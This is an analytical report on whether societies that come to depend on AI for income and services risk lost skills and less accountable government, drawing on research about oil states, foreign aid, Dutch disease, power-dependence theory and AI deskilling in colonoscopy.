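# Human dependence on AI and the evidence from oil states, foreign aid and taxation

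## The question and the argument behind it

Human dependence on AI means relying on AI systems for things that people could not replace quickly enough, or give up, without severe hardship. The term can describe a single student's reliance on a chatbot, but the larger worry is that AI might replace the labour of a country's people as the source of most of what the country consumes and most of what its state spends. This condition has no settled name, so this report calls it "AI provision".

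Suppose a country has come to depend on AI, and this has gone well. Machines that hardly anyone understands grow its food, balance its power grid and read its hospital scans. The government lives on taxes from the few firms that own the machines, and it pays every household a comfortable allowance. Then suppose the machines stop, long after the people who knew how to run the grid without them have retired. Or suppose the government becomes cruel, or just careless, and citizens who want to resist it find that it needs neither their taxes nor their work. What could the people still do?

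No such country exists, but some partly resemble it. Several states around the Persian Gulf have relied for decades on income from oil, which a few per cent of their workers produce. Other states have received much of their budget from foreign donors. Political scientists have studied for half a century how such money affects a government and the people under it, and whether people who pay taxes get more say over their government. Nearly all of that research had nothing to do with AI, which is one reason to be careful when applying it to AI.

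### Rent and the rentier state

In economics, rent is income from owning something scarce, beyond what it costs to produce. If a barrel of oil costs ten dollars to extract and ship and sells for seventy, most of the remaining sixty is rent, which goes to the field's owner. In *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, the Egyptian economist Beblawi (1987) starts from Adam Smith's distinction that high wages or profits cause high prices, while high rent results from them. Every economy has some rent, and Beblawi does not condemn rent in itself. A rentier is someone who lives on rent, taking a share of what a society produces without helping to produce it.

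A rentier state gets a large part of its revenue from rents rather than from taxing its people's work and trade. Windfall revenue is a wider term that covers any public money that does not come from citizens' taxes, including oil royalties, foreign aid and national government grants to towns. The wider term is useful because it includes these grants, and comparing hundreds of towns in one country is more reliable than comparing a few dozen oil states.

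Economists of the early twentieth century used the phrase "rentier state" for European countries that lent money to foreign governments (Ross 2001, *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*). Hussein Mahdavy gave it its present meaning in a 1970 essay on Iran, using it for states that receive substantial rents from foreign people, companies or governments. He put the turning point in Iran's economy at roughly 1950 to 1956. Between 1910 and 1950, oil never brought in more than 15% of Iranian government revenue, according to calculations in the Encyclopaedia Iranica.

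Beblawi and the political economist Giacomo Luciani then developed the idea into a theory of politics in *The Rentier State*, a volume they edited in 1987. Beblawi's definition has four parts. First, rents must predominate in the economy, which he concedes is a matter of judgment. Second, they must come from abroad, because domestic rents require a productive sector at home to pay them, while foreign buyers can sustain a country that produces very little. Third, only a few people generate the wealth, and the rest distribute or spend it. A country that lives off tourism therefore falls outside the definition if tourism employs most of the population. Fourth, the government must be the main recipient of the rents.

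The Arab oil states of the 1980s closely fitted the idea of a rentier state. By Beblawi's figures, oil supplied more than 90% of their budget revenue and at least 95% of their exports, while no more than 2 to 3% of the labour force worked in producing and distributing the oil wealth. In his account, everyone else got a share of the money as it passed down through society. In the early 1950s the ruler of Kuwait began buying land from notable families at prices that bore little relation to its market value. Most citizens who wanted a government job got one. A foreigner who wanted to practise a trade needed a local sponsor, who lent his name and took a cut. Beblawi thought these arrangements created a "rentier mentality", in which people stop expecting rewards to depend on work or risk.

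His claim about taxation takes up only a few lines of the chapter. He writes that citizens with virtually no taxes to pay are far less demanding about political participation, and that the state's budget becomes a list of promises to spend. Luciani similarly distinguished states that live off a productive economy from states that allocate money from outside it. The claim about taxation rests on a familiar reading of early modern England and France, in which monarchs needed money and the people they tried to tax demanded a voice in return. The general version, which the political scientist Moore calls the fiscal contract proposition, is that governments that depend on broad taxes tend towards accountability, meaning that citizens can learn what the government does and can punish or replace it.

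Beblawi describes this pattern but does not test it. Testing it in the Gulf would have been difficult because, as Ross points out, virtually every government in the Middle East had been authoritarian since independence. There were hardly any other governments in the region to compare them with, and religion or colonial history might also explain the authoritarianism. Even in the Middle East, some specialists doubted that taxation led to pressure for democracy. Ross cites John Waterbury, who granted that predatory taxes had set off revolts, especially in the countryside, but saw "no translation of tax burden into pressures for democratization".

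### From oil to AI

Two works from 2025 apply the theory to AI. The more direct is *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays published that April. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can threaten a ruler's hold on power, through votes or revolt. On this view, schools, courts and safety nets are largely investments in a population worth taxing. Once AI does the work, those investments no longer bring a return, and powerful actors "will lose their incentives to invest in people". This loss of incentive is the intelligence curse, named after the resource curse, the finding that countries rich in oil or minerals often do worse than others. In its political form, the resource curse is the claim that resource income, above all from oil, makes government less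 accountable or more corrupt.

By the rough yardstick in *The Intelligence Curse*, the curse is taking hold when ordinary states' accounts begin to resemble those of oil producers. In 2022 corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the revenue of the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, while oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine expect states to rely less and less on income tax and more on taxing AI companies and the firms around them. But a high share of revenue from one source cannot be a sufficient sign of trouble, because Norway is among the best-governed countries in the world. Drago and Laine attribute this to the democracy and civil service it had before it found oil.

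Drago and Laine nevertheless expect AI to be worse than oil. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and staff its army, but AI with robotics could replace people in those jobs too. Oil also runs out, which gives a far-sighted ruler some reason to train the population for other work, whereas AI has no such end date. They put little trust in a basic income funded by taxing AI firms, because a country that levied the tax might fall behind rivals that did not.

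In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) had reached a similar conclusion three months earlier, with a broader argument about economies, cultures and states. These systems broadly give people what they want, they argue, partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The other reason, which they think may matter more, is that the systems need human labour and thought to run, and so cannot stray too far from human needs. If AI takes over that labour and thought, the systems will no longer depend on people, and people's ability to steer them will weaken too. The paper calls this slow loss of influence gradual disempowerment. Competition that rewards firms and governments for using fewer people is enough to cause it, even if AIs never plot against people and their abilities never jump suddenly.

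Kulveit and colleagues make a claim about revenue close to Drago and Laine's. They argue that states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits "will have little incentive to ensure citizens' representation", and cite rentier states as an existing example. They add that a government cannot treat its population too badly while its police and soldiers come from that population and can refuse orders. Automated forces would remove this check. They also see a danger in the most popular remedy, which is to tax AI firms and pay everyone an income. This would deal with poverty, but it would give the state more economic leverage over its citizens just as they lost their leverage over the state.

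The two works differ on how people would live. Drago and Laine expect most people to end up with no income of their own and a state that has little reason to help them. Kulveit and colleagues allow for that outcome, which they call absolute disempowerment, but also describe relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous and cease to matter. The relative kind is closer to the Gulf that Beblawi described, where the state provided free or nearly free health care and schooling, sometimes of very good quality. Oil autocracies have produced both outcomes, as Drago and Laine show with Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Neither work tests the link between taxation and accountability. Both take it from earlier research, much of it on oil states, so their case depends on how good that research is.

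### The argument in five premises

With the steps spelled out, some of which the two works leave implicit, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI will supply most of people's income and most of the services they use.
2. Skills that people do not use, and institutions that they do not need, decay.
3. Rulers who do not need their citizens' taxes or work answer to them less.
4. People cannot rebuild what they have lost in the time that a crisis allows.
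5. Income from AI acts on a government as income from oil or aid does.

Premise 1 is a forecast about technology and markets. It stands here for argument's sake, and what follows tests the other four.

Premise 2 covers skills that people never learn as well as skills that fade from disuse. Once people expect a machine to take over a task, they and their employers see less point in learning it, so the skill starts to decline before the machine arrives. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. Evidence about pilots who have flown on autopilot for years may be of little use for understanding young people who never trained as pilots.

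Premise 3 depends on citizens' bargaining power, meaning what they can withhold from a ruler and how much losing it would hurt the ruler. Citizens can withhold taxes, work, military service and, in a democracy, votes. A government that no longer needs their taxes may still need their votes, and much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists is about how much power those votes would keep once the taxes are gone.

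The argument depends heavily on premise 4. People have always given up skills when something better replaced them, and few regret being unable to thresh grain by hand. The loss becomes dangerous only if the replacement can fail and recovery would then take longer than people can wait. Drago and Laine, like Kulveit and colleagues, write of changes that may become permanent, but they argue mainly from incentives rather than from cases in which a society tried to recover and could not.

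The argument needs premise 5 because nobody has yet observed a state that relies on AI for its revenue. The evidence on oil could be sound and still be of little use for predicting the effects of AI, if AI profits reach governments by a different path. The source of the money may differ, since Beblawi's definition requires that the rent come from abroad, while a country with its own AI firms would tax them at home.

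### Failure of supply and misrule

The opening example contained two dangers that should be treated separately. One is failure of supply, in which the machines, or whoever controls them, stop delivering. The other is misrule, in which deliveries continue, perhaps for everyone or perhaps only for those who obey, but citizens can no longer correct their government.

A failure of AI supply and misrule can each occur without the other. A well-run democracy could lose its AI supplier overnight in a war, while an autocracy could maintain its supply for a century. The fear of a supply failure assumes that unused skills decay and that people cannot restore them in time; the source of the state's revenue matters little to it. The fear of misrule assumes that rulers neglect people they do not need, and that AI income would free them from that need as oil income is said to have done. This second argument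 does not depend on whether citizens could still repair a generator, although the slowness of recovery becomes relevant to how long the misrule would last.

Misrule has also been studied more than failure of supply. There are hundreds of studies of oil, aid and taxes, with large samples and long-running disputes over method. The evidence on failure of supply is more scattered, and consists of measurements of how well people do a task themselves after a machine has done it for them, and histories of places where some outside support ended. The two problems also need different remedies. Storing spare parts protects against breakdowns and a strong parliament protects against misrule, but neither helps with the other problem.

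### How researchers test such claims

Much of the dispute over oil and taxation is about method, and five designs come up again and again.

Researchers use a *cross-country comparison* to test across many countries whether, for example, those with more oil are also less democratic after accounting for other differences between them. Ross's 2001 article was an early example, with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. The standing objection is that an unmeasured factor may affect both the oil and the politics. Ross (2013), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, gives the example of corruption or endless conflict, which could leave a country with a bad government and little economic activity outside its resource sector.

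A statistical model with *country fixed effects* compares each country only with itself in other years, which removes the influence of anything constant about it, such as its colonial past. It does not remove the influence of causes that change over time.

An *event study* lines cases up by the date of an event, such as an oil discovery, and tracks the outcome before and after it. If the outcome was already changing before the event, the event is probably not the cause.

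A *natural experiment* compares places that received money with places that did not, where an accident of law, geography or world prices made the difference. Its weak point is the assumption that the accident was unrelated to how those places are governed, which critics can nearly always contest.

In a *randomised experiment* the researcher assigns treatments at random, for instance by drawing lots to decide which volunteers pay a tax and which get the same sum as a gift. The groups then differ only by chance, so this design gives the clearest evidence of cause and effect. But researchers cannot assign oil fields at random, and these experiments are limited to small sums and short periods, so claims about whole states have to be tested with the other four designs.

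## What it means to depend on a supplier

A person, firm or country depends on a supplier if it could not replace the supplier or do without the supply in time, or could do so only with more expense or hardship than it could bear. Relying on a supplier only means using what it provides. People who buy their bread from one baker rely on her, but they do not depend on her, because if she closes they can walk to another shop or eat rice.

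Dependence concerns a particular supply over a particular period. A household can go an evening without electricity, but a patient on a ventilator may not survive ten minutes without it. Stocks allow more time, so a country with six months of grain in its silos has about six months to find another seller. Dependence comes in degrees because how much hardship is bearable is a matter of judgment, and sensible people could disagree about whether a given country is dependent.

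Specialisation and trade both involve reliance, but neither has to involve dependence. A specialist concentrates on one kind of work and relies on others for the rest, but those others may all be easy to replace. Trading partners supply each other, so a country may depend on a partner that depends on it just as much, or hardly at all.

Reliance can also turn into dependence without any change in the supplier or what it supplies. An airline merely relies on its autopilots as long as its pilots can land by hand. If the pilots lose that skill, the airline depends on the autopilots.

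### How dependence gives a supplier power

The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to calling people or groups "powerful" without adding over whom. Power, he argued, belongs to a relationship. One party's dependence on another rises with how much it wants what the other provides. It falls with how easily it could get the same thing elsewhere, after counting what the alternatives would cost. If D<sub>ab</sub> is A's dependence on B, and P<sub>ab</sub> is A's power over B, then

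P<sub>ab</sub> = D<sub>ba</sub>
P<sub>ba</sub> = D<sub>ab</sub>

In Emerson's account, A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, and B's power over A equals A's dependence on B. He defines A's power as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, so it may stay invisible until A demands something that B would rather refuse. A home builder who needs a loan depends on a lender more if she badly wants the house, and less if she could borrow elsewhere. Two parties who depend on each other equally may still each have a great deal of power over the other.

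Emerson uses an example of two children to show how the balance in a relationship can shift. The children are each other's only playmate, and they take turns choosing the game. Then a third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends only the first. The first child now needs the second less and slowly comes to dominate, although the second has not changed. The intelligence curse has the same structure, with the state as the first child, its citizens as the second and AI as the third. Citizens' work and taxes could be worth as much as before and still give them less influence, because the state has another source of work and revenue.

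Emerson describes four ways of restoring the balance. The weaker party can want the thing less, find other sources, or unite with other weaker parties so that the stronger one has nowhere else to go. The stronger party can also come to value the relationship more, usually, in Emerson's account, because the weaker one gives it status. A country that buys all its AI from one foreign company might give up some uses, keep trained staff in reserve, bargain jointly with other buyers, or offer the company something it would not want to lose, such as cheap electricity for its data centres.

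People can also adjust their values so that the stronger party's demands hurt less. Emerson calls this cost reduction and separates it from the other four because it leaves the imbalance unchanged. Someone who has learned not to mind one demand is just as exposed to the next. A population that feels comfortable with its supplier may therefore be as dependent as before.

The economist Albert Hirschman had already applied similar reasoning to states in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Trade usually benefits both countries, but stopping it may hurt one far more than the other, and the country with less to lose can use that difference to gain political influence. Hirschman called this the influence effect. His main case was Nazi Germany's trade with the smaller countries of south-eastern Europe. They sold much of their produce to Germany, which could have managed without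 any one of them.

According to Hirschman, a country whose trade is stopped loses the benefits of that trade and also suffers while its exporters look for new buyers and its workers move to other jobs. A generous trading partner can therefore gain more influence than a stingy one, because its partners have more to lose. A very cheap and very good AI service would give the company selling it this kind of influence, whether or not the company had any political aims. Few people read Hirschman's book when it came out, but the economic historian Barry Eichengreen wrote in 2026 that it was now redefining how people understand trade.

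### Power that nobody uses

A supplier can have power in this sense for decades without using it. The philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, which he calls republican after the Roman republic, centres on such unused power. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) writes that one agent dominates another in a choice if it can interfere in that choice more or less at will. Interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these.

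Pettit gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking about politics but lets her speak freely at election time. She can say what she likes, but only with her employer's permission. He told the online magazine Persuasion that the Romans made the same point with the image of a slave whose master is kind and gentle. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) uses another image, in which every door in front of a person is open but a doorkeeper could shut any of them at will.

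A supplier can fall within this definition, even though a company that stops selling may seem only to have stopped helping. Suppose a water company announces that it will cut off anyone who criticises it. The announcement is a form of interference because it attaches a penalty to criticism. The threat works only on customers who have no other source of water, so its force comes from their dependence on the company.

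Pettit wants people to be free from another's will, which does not require them to be self-sufficient. He prefers the old word "independency" to "independence" because the modern word suggests freedom from every contingency. He thinks people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, even if that protection is not complete.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks subordination, meaning having a lower rank than another person, is a more basic wrong than domination. Pettit says that subordination in Kolodny's sense exists only between individual people, whereas a collective agent can also dominate. Pettit's concept is therefore easier to apply to a company or government that controls an AI supply.

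Power over people also differs from people's power to do things, and Bales (2024) applies this distinction to AI in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. He uses "incapacitation" for the loss of people's capacity to build a good life and "domination" for illegitimate power over others. A basketball coach does not disempower a team, because the coach has power over it with its consent and for its benefit. A failure of supply roughly threatens incapacitation, while misrule is closer to domination.

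### Four cases

Most people in a city could not grow enough food to live on. They depend on farming but not on any particular farmer, because thousands of farms sell into the same market, so no farmer can tell the city how to vote. This would change if the farms merged, or if a single company came to run all the lorries and warehouses between the farms and the shops. A drought or a fuel shortage could still hit all the farms together, so having many suppliers protects the city better against coercion by one supplier than against a general shortage.

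A hospital cannot easily replace the electricity grid, since there is usually only one. A generator with three days of fuel will keep it running through a storm, but not through a month without power. The danger is mainly that the supply will fail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, followers of the republican theory of freedom tend to hold that only agents can dominate, so a storm or a corroded cable dominates nobody. Pettit holds that a natural obstacle limits what people are capable of, but a choice is properly unfree only when another agent controls it. The company that runs the grid is an agent. But if the law forbids it to cut off a hospital because of a grievance against the director, and courts would enforce that law quickly, the hospital depends on the company without being at its mercy.

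A country with two rival AI suppliers may well be safer than a country with one, because each company knows that its customer can leave, which limits what it can demand. But the second supplier is an alternative only if it could take over the first one's whole load before the damage became serious. It might lack the computing capacity, or ministries and hospitals might have spent ten years building their software around its rival. The two companies could also fail together if they bought their chips from the same manufacturer or answered to the same foreign government. And competition between them does nothing to preserve human skill, so the country could still end up with nobody who can run the grid without them.

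Philosophers disagree about a benevolent supplier that could withdraw at will. Its good intentions make a failure less likely but do not make it easier to replace, so the customer is as dependent as before. On Pettit's view the customer is also dominated. In *Super-AI*, a Charles Sturt University news article about his work, the philosopher Morgan Luck accepts for the sake of argument that a friendly, vastly intelligent AI might leave people less free. He denies that this alone would make the arrangement bad, provided the AI gave people as much freedom as it could while keeping the ability to interfere for good reasons.

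Luck has a point, since people sometimes accept less freedom in exchange for other goods. But his condition is hard to meet. Companies and governments change hands, and someone who depends on a good supplier cannot leave when it becomes a bad one. An enforceable duty to supply would protect people better than good intentions, but a court can impose that duty only on a supplier weaker than itself.

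### The division of labour

People have relied on strangers for centuries, and it has made them much richer. Any account of dependence that condemns this is mistaken. The most famous example opens Adam Smith's *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776). In the chapter *Of the Division of Labor*, he describes ten workers who divide up the making of pins and produce more than 48,000 a day, or 4,800 each. Smith thought that each of them, working alone and untrained, could not have made twenty a day, and perhaps not even one.

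Smith also thought that commerce had made people freer. In a country without trade, a great landowner could do little with his surplus food except feed other people, and the people he fed had to obey him. Smith gives the example of Cameron of Lochiel, a Scottish gentleman who took 800 of his own people into the rebellion of 1745, though his rents never exceeded £500 a year. Once merchants offered luxuries, landowners lost their followers because they spent the income that could have supported a thousand men on something like "a pair of diamond buckles".

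According to Smith, a rich man's spending still supported as many people as before, but he now paid perhaps a hundredth or a thousandth of each person's living, so they could manage without him. A tradesman with a hundred or a thousand customers was "not absolutely dependent upon any one of them". Leases had a similar effect in the countryside. A tenant whom the landlord could turn out at any time had to do as he was told. Under a long lease, the landlord still owned the land but could not take it back at will, so the tenant owed him only what the lease or the law required.

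This objection succeeds against anyone who thinks that reliance is bad in itself or that people should aim at self-sufficiency. Relying on many people may be the best protection against depending on any one of them. But that protection comes from having many customers and suppliers, and laws that enforce their agreements, and AI provision could remove some of these safeguards.

One difference would be that a single supplier performed many functions at once. If a bakery fails, the doctors, engineers and lorry drivers carry on, and some of them help to get bread to the town. If one AI system did all of these jobs and failed, they would all stop together, and restoring each would depend on restoring the others. The supplier could also threaten to withdraw everything at once, which would give it more power than a separate monopolist in each trade would have.

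The other difference is that there might be no reserve of human skill anywhere. When a factory burns down today, workers in other factories still know the trade, and a region that loses its doctors can hire from elsewhere. With specialisation, most people lose a skill but some keep it. If machines replaced every specialist, there would be nobody to hire and nobody to teach beginners.

Neither difference is a necessary feature of AI. Many competing firms might supply it, or people might run it on their own machines, and a government could pay some people to keep practising. Smith's history is less reassuring about income. Lords dismissed the followers they no longer needed and cleared tenants from farms that needed fewer workers. The people they sent away could become independent only where somebody else would pay for their work, and under AI provision most of that demand has, by definition,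 gone.

### What an interruption might cost

A small calculation shows how the benefits of reliance compare with the risk. All the figures are assumptions that keep the arithmetic simple.

Suppose a country hands some function over to AI and gains 5% of that function's output every year. Unaided capacity, meaning what people could produce without the AI, starts at 100 and falls by 10% a year. After ten years it is 100 × 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35. Then the AI fails permanently, and people rebuild their capacity by 13 points a year for five years. The last column shows the same failure in a country that has held regular drills and kept its capacity at 90.

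| Year after the failure | Output without drills | Shortfall without drills | Shortfall with drills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 65 | 10 |
| 2 | 48 | 52 | 8 |
| 3 | 61 | 39 | 6 |
| 4 | 74 | 26 | 4 |
| 5 | 87 | 13 | 2 |
| Total | | 195 | 30 |

Without drills, the country loses 1.95 years of output. If the chance of such a failure is 2% a year, the expected yearly loss is 0.02 × 1.95, or 3.9% of a year's output. That is less than the 5% gain, so reliance still leaves the country 1.1% better off. The net gain falls to zero when the yearly chance of failure reaches 5 ÷ 195, or about 2.6%.

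The result depends on how long the reliance has lasted. After 17 years, capacity would be down to about 17, a failure would mean losing 2.5 years of output, and the expected loss would equal the gain. A policy that made sense in year ten would do more harm than good by year twenty, even with the same risk and yearly benefit. Slow recovery matters just as much. If rebuilding took ten equal steps instead of five, a failure after ten years would mean losing nearly 3.6 years of output, and reliance would stop being worthwhile at a 1.4% yearly chance of failure.

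Suppose drills cost 1% of output a year and reduce the loss from a failure to 0.3 years of output. The expected loss would then be 0.6% of output a year, and the country's 5% gain would shrink to 3.4%, compared with 1.1% without drills. On these figures, drills are worth paying for whenever the yearly chance of failure exceeds about 0.6%. Companies might still not hold them, because a company that pays for drills bears the whole cost while much of the benefit goes to other people, and a competitor that skips them can charge less.

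The most serious fault of the calculation is that it treats all output as alike. A country could manage for a year on 35% of its usual supply of films, but on 35% of its usual food many people would die, and no later recovery would make up for that. An average also does not distinguish a small loss every year from a single catastrophe, which most people would give up a good deal to avoid. Some losses might be permanent, if the last people who could teach a skill had died or if rebuilding one function required another that had also failed. Evidence is needed to establish how far skills fade in practice and how long societies have taken to recover after losing a supply.

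The expected loss also leaves out the supplier's power. The 2% is calculated as if failure were an accident, but a supplier may decide when to stop, and it can gain a great deal just by threatening to. A country without drills would lose almost two years of output if the supplier stopped, so it has a strong reason to give in. A country that has kept its capacity at 90 would lose less than a third of a year of output and could more easily refuse.

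## Whether people lose skills they no longer use

The second premise of the argument covers two kinds of loss. Fading is when people get worse at a skill they have, and missed learning is when they never become good at a skill. A third kind is the loss of a trade, when the trade disappears along with everyone who could teach it. Fading is the same as deskilling in the strict sense, which means a measurable fall in what people can do unaided after a machine or another party has done it for them.

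The three losses differ mainly in how hard they are to reverse. Someone whose skill has faded usually relearns it faster than a beginner would learn it. Someone who never learned needs the full training, but can get it as long as there are teachers. When no one is left who knows a trade, someone has to work it out again from records or from scratch.

The evidence from oil economies spans decades and is mostly about skills that people never learned and trades that disappeared. The studies of AI cover skills that fade without use and skills that people never learn, but few last longer than a school term.

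### How a resource boom shrinks other industries

*The Economist* coined the phrase "Dutch disease" in 1977 for the troubles of Dutch manufacturing after the discovery of a huge gas field at Groningen. *Booming Sector and De-Industrialisation in a Small Open Economy* (1982), by the economists Max Corden and Peter Neary, set out the standard model, in which a boom draws workers away from factories.

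Oil income can hurt other exporters in two ways. The oil industry hires workers away from them by offering high wages, though this matters little where oil needs few workers. The government and households also spend much of the new income at home, on building work, restaurants and offices. These businesses can raise their prices and wages because they face little foreign competition. A factory that exports has to match the higher wages but cannot raise its prices, which the world market sets. The oil money also pushes up the exchange rate, so each dollar the factory earns abroad is worth less at home. If the government fixes the exchange rate, as most Gulf governments do, local prices rise instead, with the same effect on exporters.

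Suppose a factory sells shirts abroad for $10 each. A dollar buys 10 units of local currency, so each shirt brings in 100 units. It costs 60 in wages and 25 in other expenses, which leaves a profit of 15. After the boom, a dollar buys only 8 units and wages rise to 70 per shirt. Each shirt now brings in 80 and costs 95, so the factory loses 15 on each one. The factory closes, even though its workers are as skilled as before and foreign customers want the shirts just as much.

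The data broadly fit the model. Torfinn Harding and Anthony Venables estimated in *The Implications of Natural Resource Exports for Nonresource Trade* (2016) that each extra dollar of resource exports reduces a country's other exports by about 74 cents, with manufacturing exports falling most.

Shrinking an industry is harmless if it can grow back when the oil runs out, but Paul Krugman showed in a 1987 model why it might not. In the model, an industry becomes more productive as it accumulates experience. Suppose each doubling of total past output cuts costs by 20%. If a foreign rival doubles its total twice while the domestic factories stand idle, its costs fall to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64% of what they were. The domestic industry then cannot compete even if wages and the exchange rate return to their old levels. The country has fallen behind because it missed the learning that its rivals went through,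 not because anyone forgot anything.

In *Dutch Disease or Agglomeration?* (2018), Hunt Allcott and Daniel Keniston looked for this lasting damage in the United States by comparing counties with more and less oil and gas across several decades of booms and busts. Factories that sold to distant markets contracted during booms, but their productivity did not fall, and manufacturing as a whole grew because some of it supplied the oil industry. This is good evidence against Krugman's mechanism within a large rich country, but weaker evidence about a small state, because a Texan factory that reopens can hire engineers from elsewhere in the country.

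### Schooling in resource economies

If oil provides most of a country's income, people may see less reason to study and governments less reason to teach them. In *Natural Resources, Education, and Economic Development* (2001), Thorvaldur Gylfason reported that countries with more of their national wealth in natural resources spent a smaller share of income on education. They also had lower secondary-school enrolment, and girls there could expect fewer years of schooling.

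Jean-Philippe Stijns found nearly the opposite in *Natural Resource Abundance and Human Capital Accumulation* (2006), where mineral wealth went with more schooling. The disagreement is largely about what to measure. Gylfason used resources as a share of a country's wealth, which is high wherever there is little other wealth, including in countries that are poor because few people have had much schooling. Measures of resource income per person avoid some of this problem and tend to give results more favorable to oil, since rich governments can afford schools.

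Comparisons within countries are easier to interpret. Dan Black, Terra McKinnish and Seth Sanders studied the 1970s coal boom in Kentucky and Pennsylvania and estimated that a lasting 10% rise in the earnings of low-skilled workers could cut high-school enrolment by as much as 5 to 7%. Teenagers left school because they could earn good wages in the mines without a diploma. But Herb Emery, Ana Ferrer and David Green found that many young people who came of age during Alberta's oil boom postponed their education and returned to it later, so the boom changed the timing of their schooling more than the amount.

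AI provision would reduce the extra income that studying brings, as the coal boom did, but by lowering what educated adults can earn rather than raising what unskilled teenagers can earn. The Kentucky result therefore gives some support to the prediction that people will study less. The Albertans returned to college because their boom ended and employers still wanted graduates. AI provision might not end, and employers might no longer want graduates.

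Test scores in the Gulf are low for such rich countries. In the 2019 round of TIMSS, an international test with a midpoint of 500, eighth-grade pupils averaged 403 in mathematics in Kuwait and 394 in Saudi Arabia. Something about schools across the region may explain these scores better than oil does, since Jordan, which has almost no oil, scored only 420, and Morocco scored 388.

### Who does the work in the Gulf

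The citizens of the Gulf monarchies are the closest example of a population that lives on work done by others. About four in five employed Kuwaitis work for the state, and foreigners hold the great majority of private jobs in Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. International Monetary Fund staff calculated that foreigners filled nearly nine in ten private jobs created in the Gulf monarchies between 2000 and 2010.

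The Gulf states differ from the textbook version of Dutch disease because employers there can bring in workers from South Asia at wages that hardly rise during a boom. Citizens stay out of private work because government jobs pay more for shorter hours. A young Kuwaiti who turns down an apprenticeship as an electrician is making a sensible choice, but because thousands of others do the same, few citizens can wire a building.

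These citizens did not lose the skills of an industrial economy, because their grandparents never had them. The region's older trades did disappear, but often not because of oil. Pearl diving, once the main export industry of Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar, collapsed around 1930, when Japanese cultured pearls and the Depression ruined its market. Oil then gave the divers' sons better opportunities than pearling. The Gulf is therefore mostly a case of people not learning new skills after other forces had already destroyed their old trades.

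Citizens of oil states did learn some skills. Saudi Aramco, the national oil company, trained Saudi engineers and managers for decades and now employs mostly Saudis. Citizens acquired a skill when the state wanted them to have it and made their jobs depend on it. Foreign workers also still have the skills that citizens lack. Losing access to foreign electricians would be a crisis for Kuwait, but it could train new ones with foreign help. That help would not be available if every country had automated the trade.

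### Oil and women's employment

Ross made the bolder claim in *Oil, Islam, and Women* (2008) that oil keeps many women in the Middle East from gaining experience of paid work. Many observers had blamed Islam for the small number of women in paid work there. In many poor countries, women first enter paid work through factories that make clothes and other cheap exports, and Dutch disease destroys these industries. Oil also raises men's wages and government payments to families, so fewer households need a second income. With fewer women at work, Ross argued, women have less political influence, and laws and customs that favor men survive.

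He supported this with data from most of the world's countries and by comparing three neighbours. Morocco and Tunisia, which had little oil, built textile industries that employed many women, while Algeria, which had oil, did not.

Pippa Norris replied in 2009 that religious and cultural traditions explained attitudes to women better than oil did. Matthew Groh and Casey Rothschild (2012) found Ross's statistical result fragile when they accounted more fully for geography. Stephan Maurer and Andrei Potlogea found no overall effect on women's employment from the discovery of large oil fields in the American South between 1900 and 1940. Oil raised the demand for men's labour, but the towns that grew around it also needed shop assistants and clerks, and employers there were willing to hire women.

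More recent events in Saudi Arabia count against any simple version of the claim. The share of Saudi women in the labour force roughly doubled between 2017 and 2022, to more than a third, after the government let women drive and relaxed many of the rules that kept them at home. The country still depended on oil during this time. Many of these women already had degrees, so they could still do paid work even though they had missed decades of experience. Ross may still be right that oil helped the old rules last so long.

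### Experienced workers who rely on a machine

The best-known evidence that AI makes trained people worse at their work comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge these doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021. The system was an image-recognition program, with little in common with a chatbot, that marked suspected growths on the screen. It was switched on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

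The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before AI arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

There is reason to be cautious about this result, because the mix of patients may have changed during the study. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, midway through, and the centres examined patients from their waiting lists instead. They did nearly twice as many examinations in the second period. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the new patients may have differed in ways the records do not show. The detection rate with AI was only 25.3%, lower than the same doctors had managed without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may exaggerate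 the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI has already made worse. A change in the patients would more simply explain both this low rate and the fall in unaided detection.

Even if AI caused the decline, three months is a short time to lose a skill built over 27 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. That would be a lapse of attention, which might pass within weeks if the AI stayed off.

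Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) ran a better test of this in Norway, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, before AI, with AI and after its removal. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors did neither better nor worse in the last phase than in the first.

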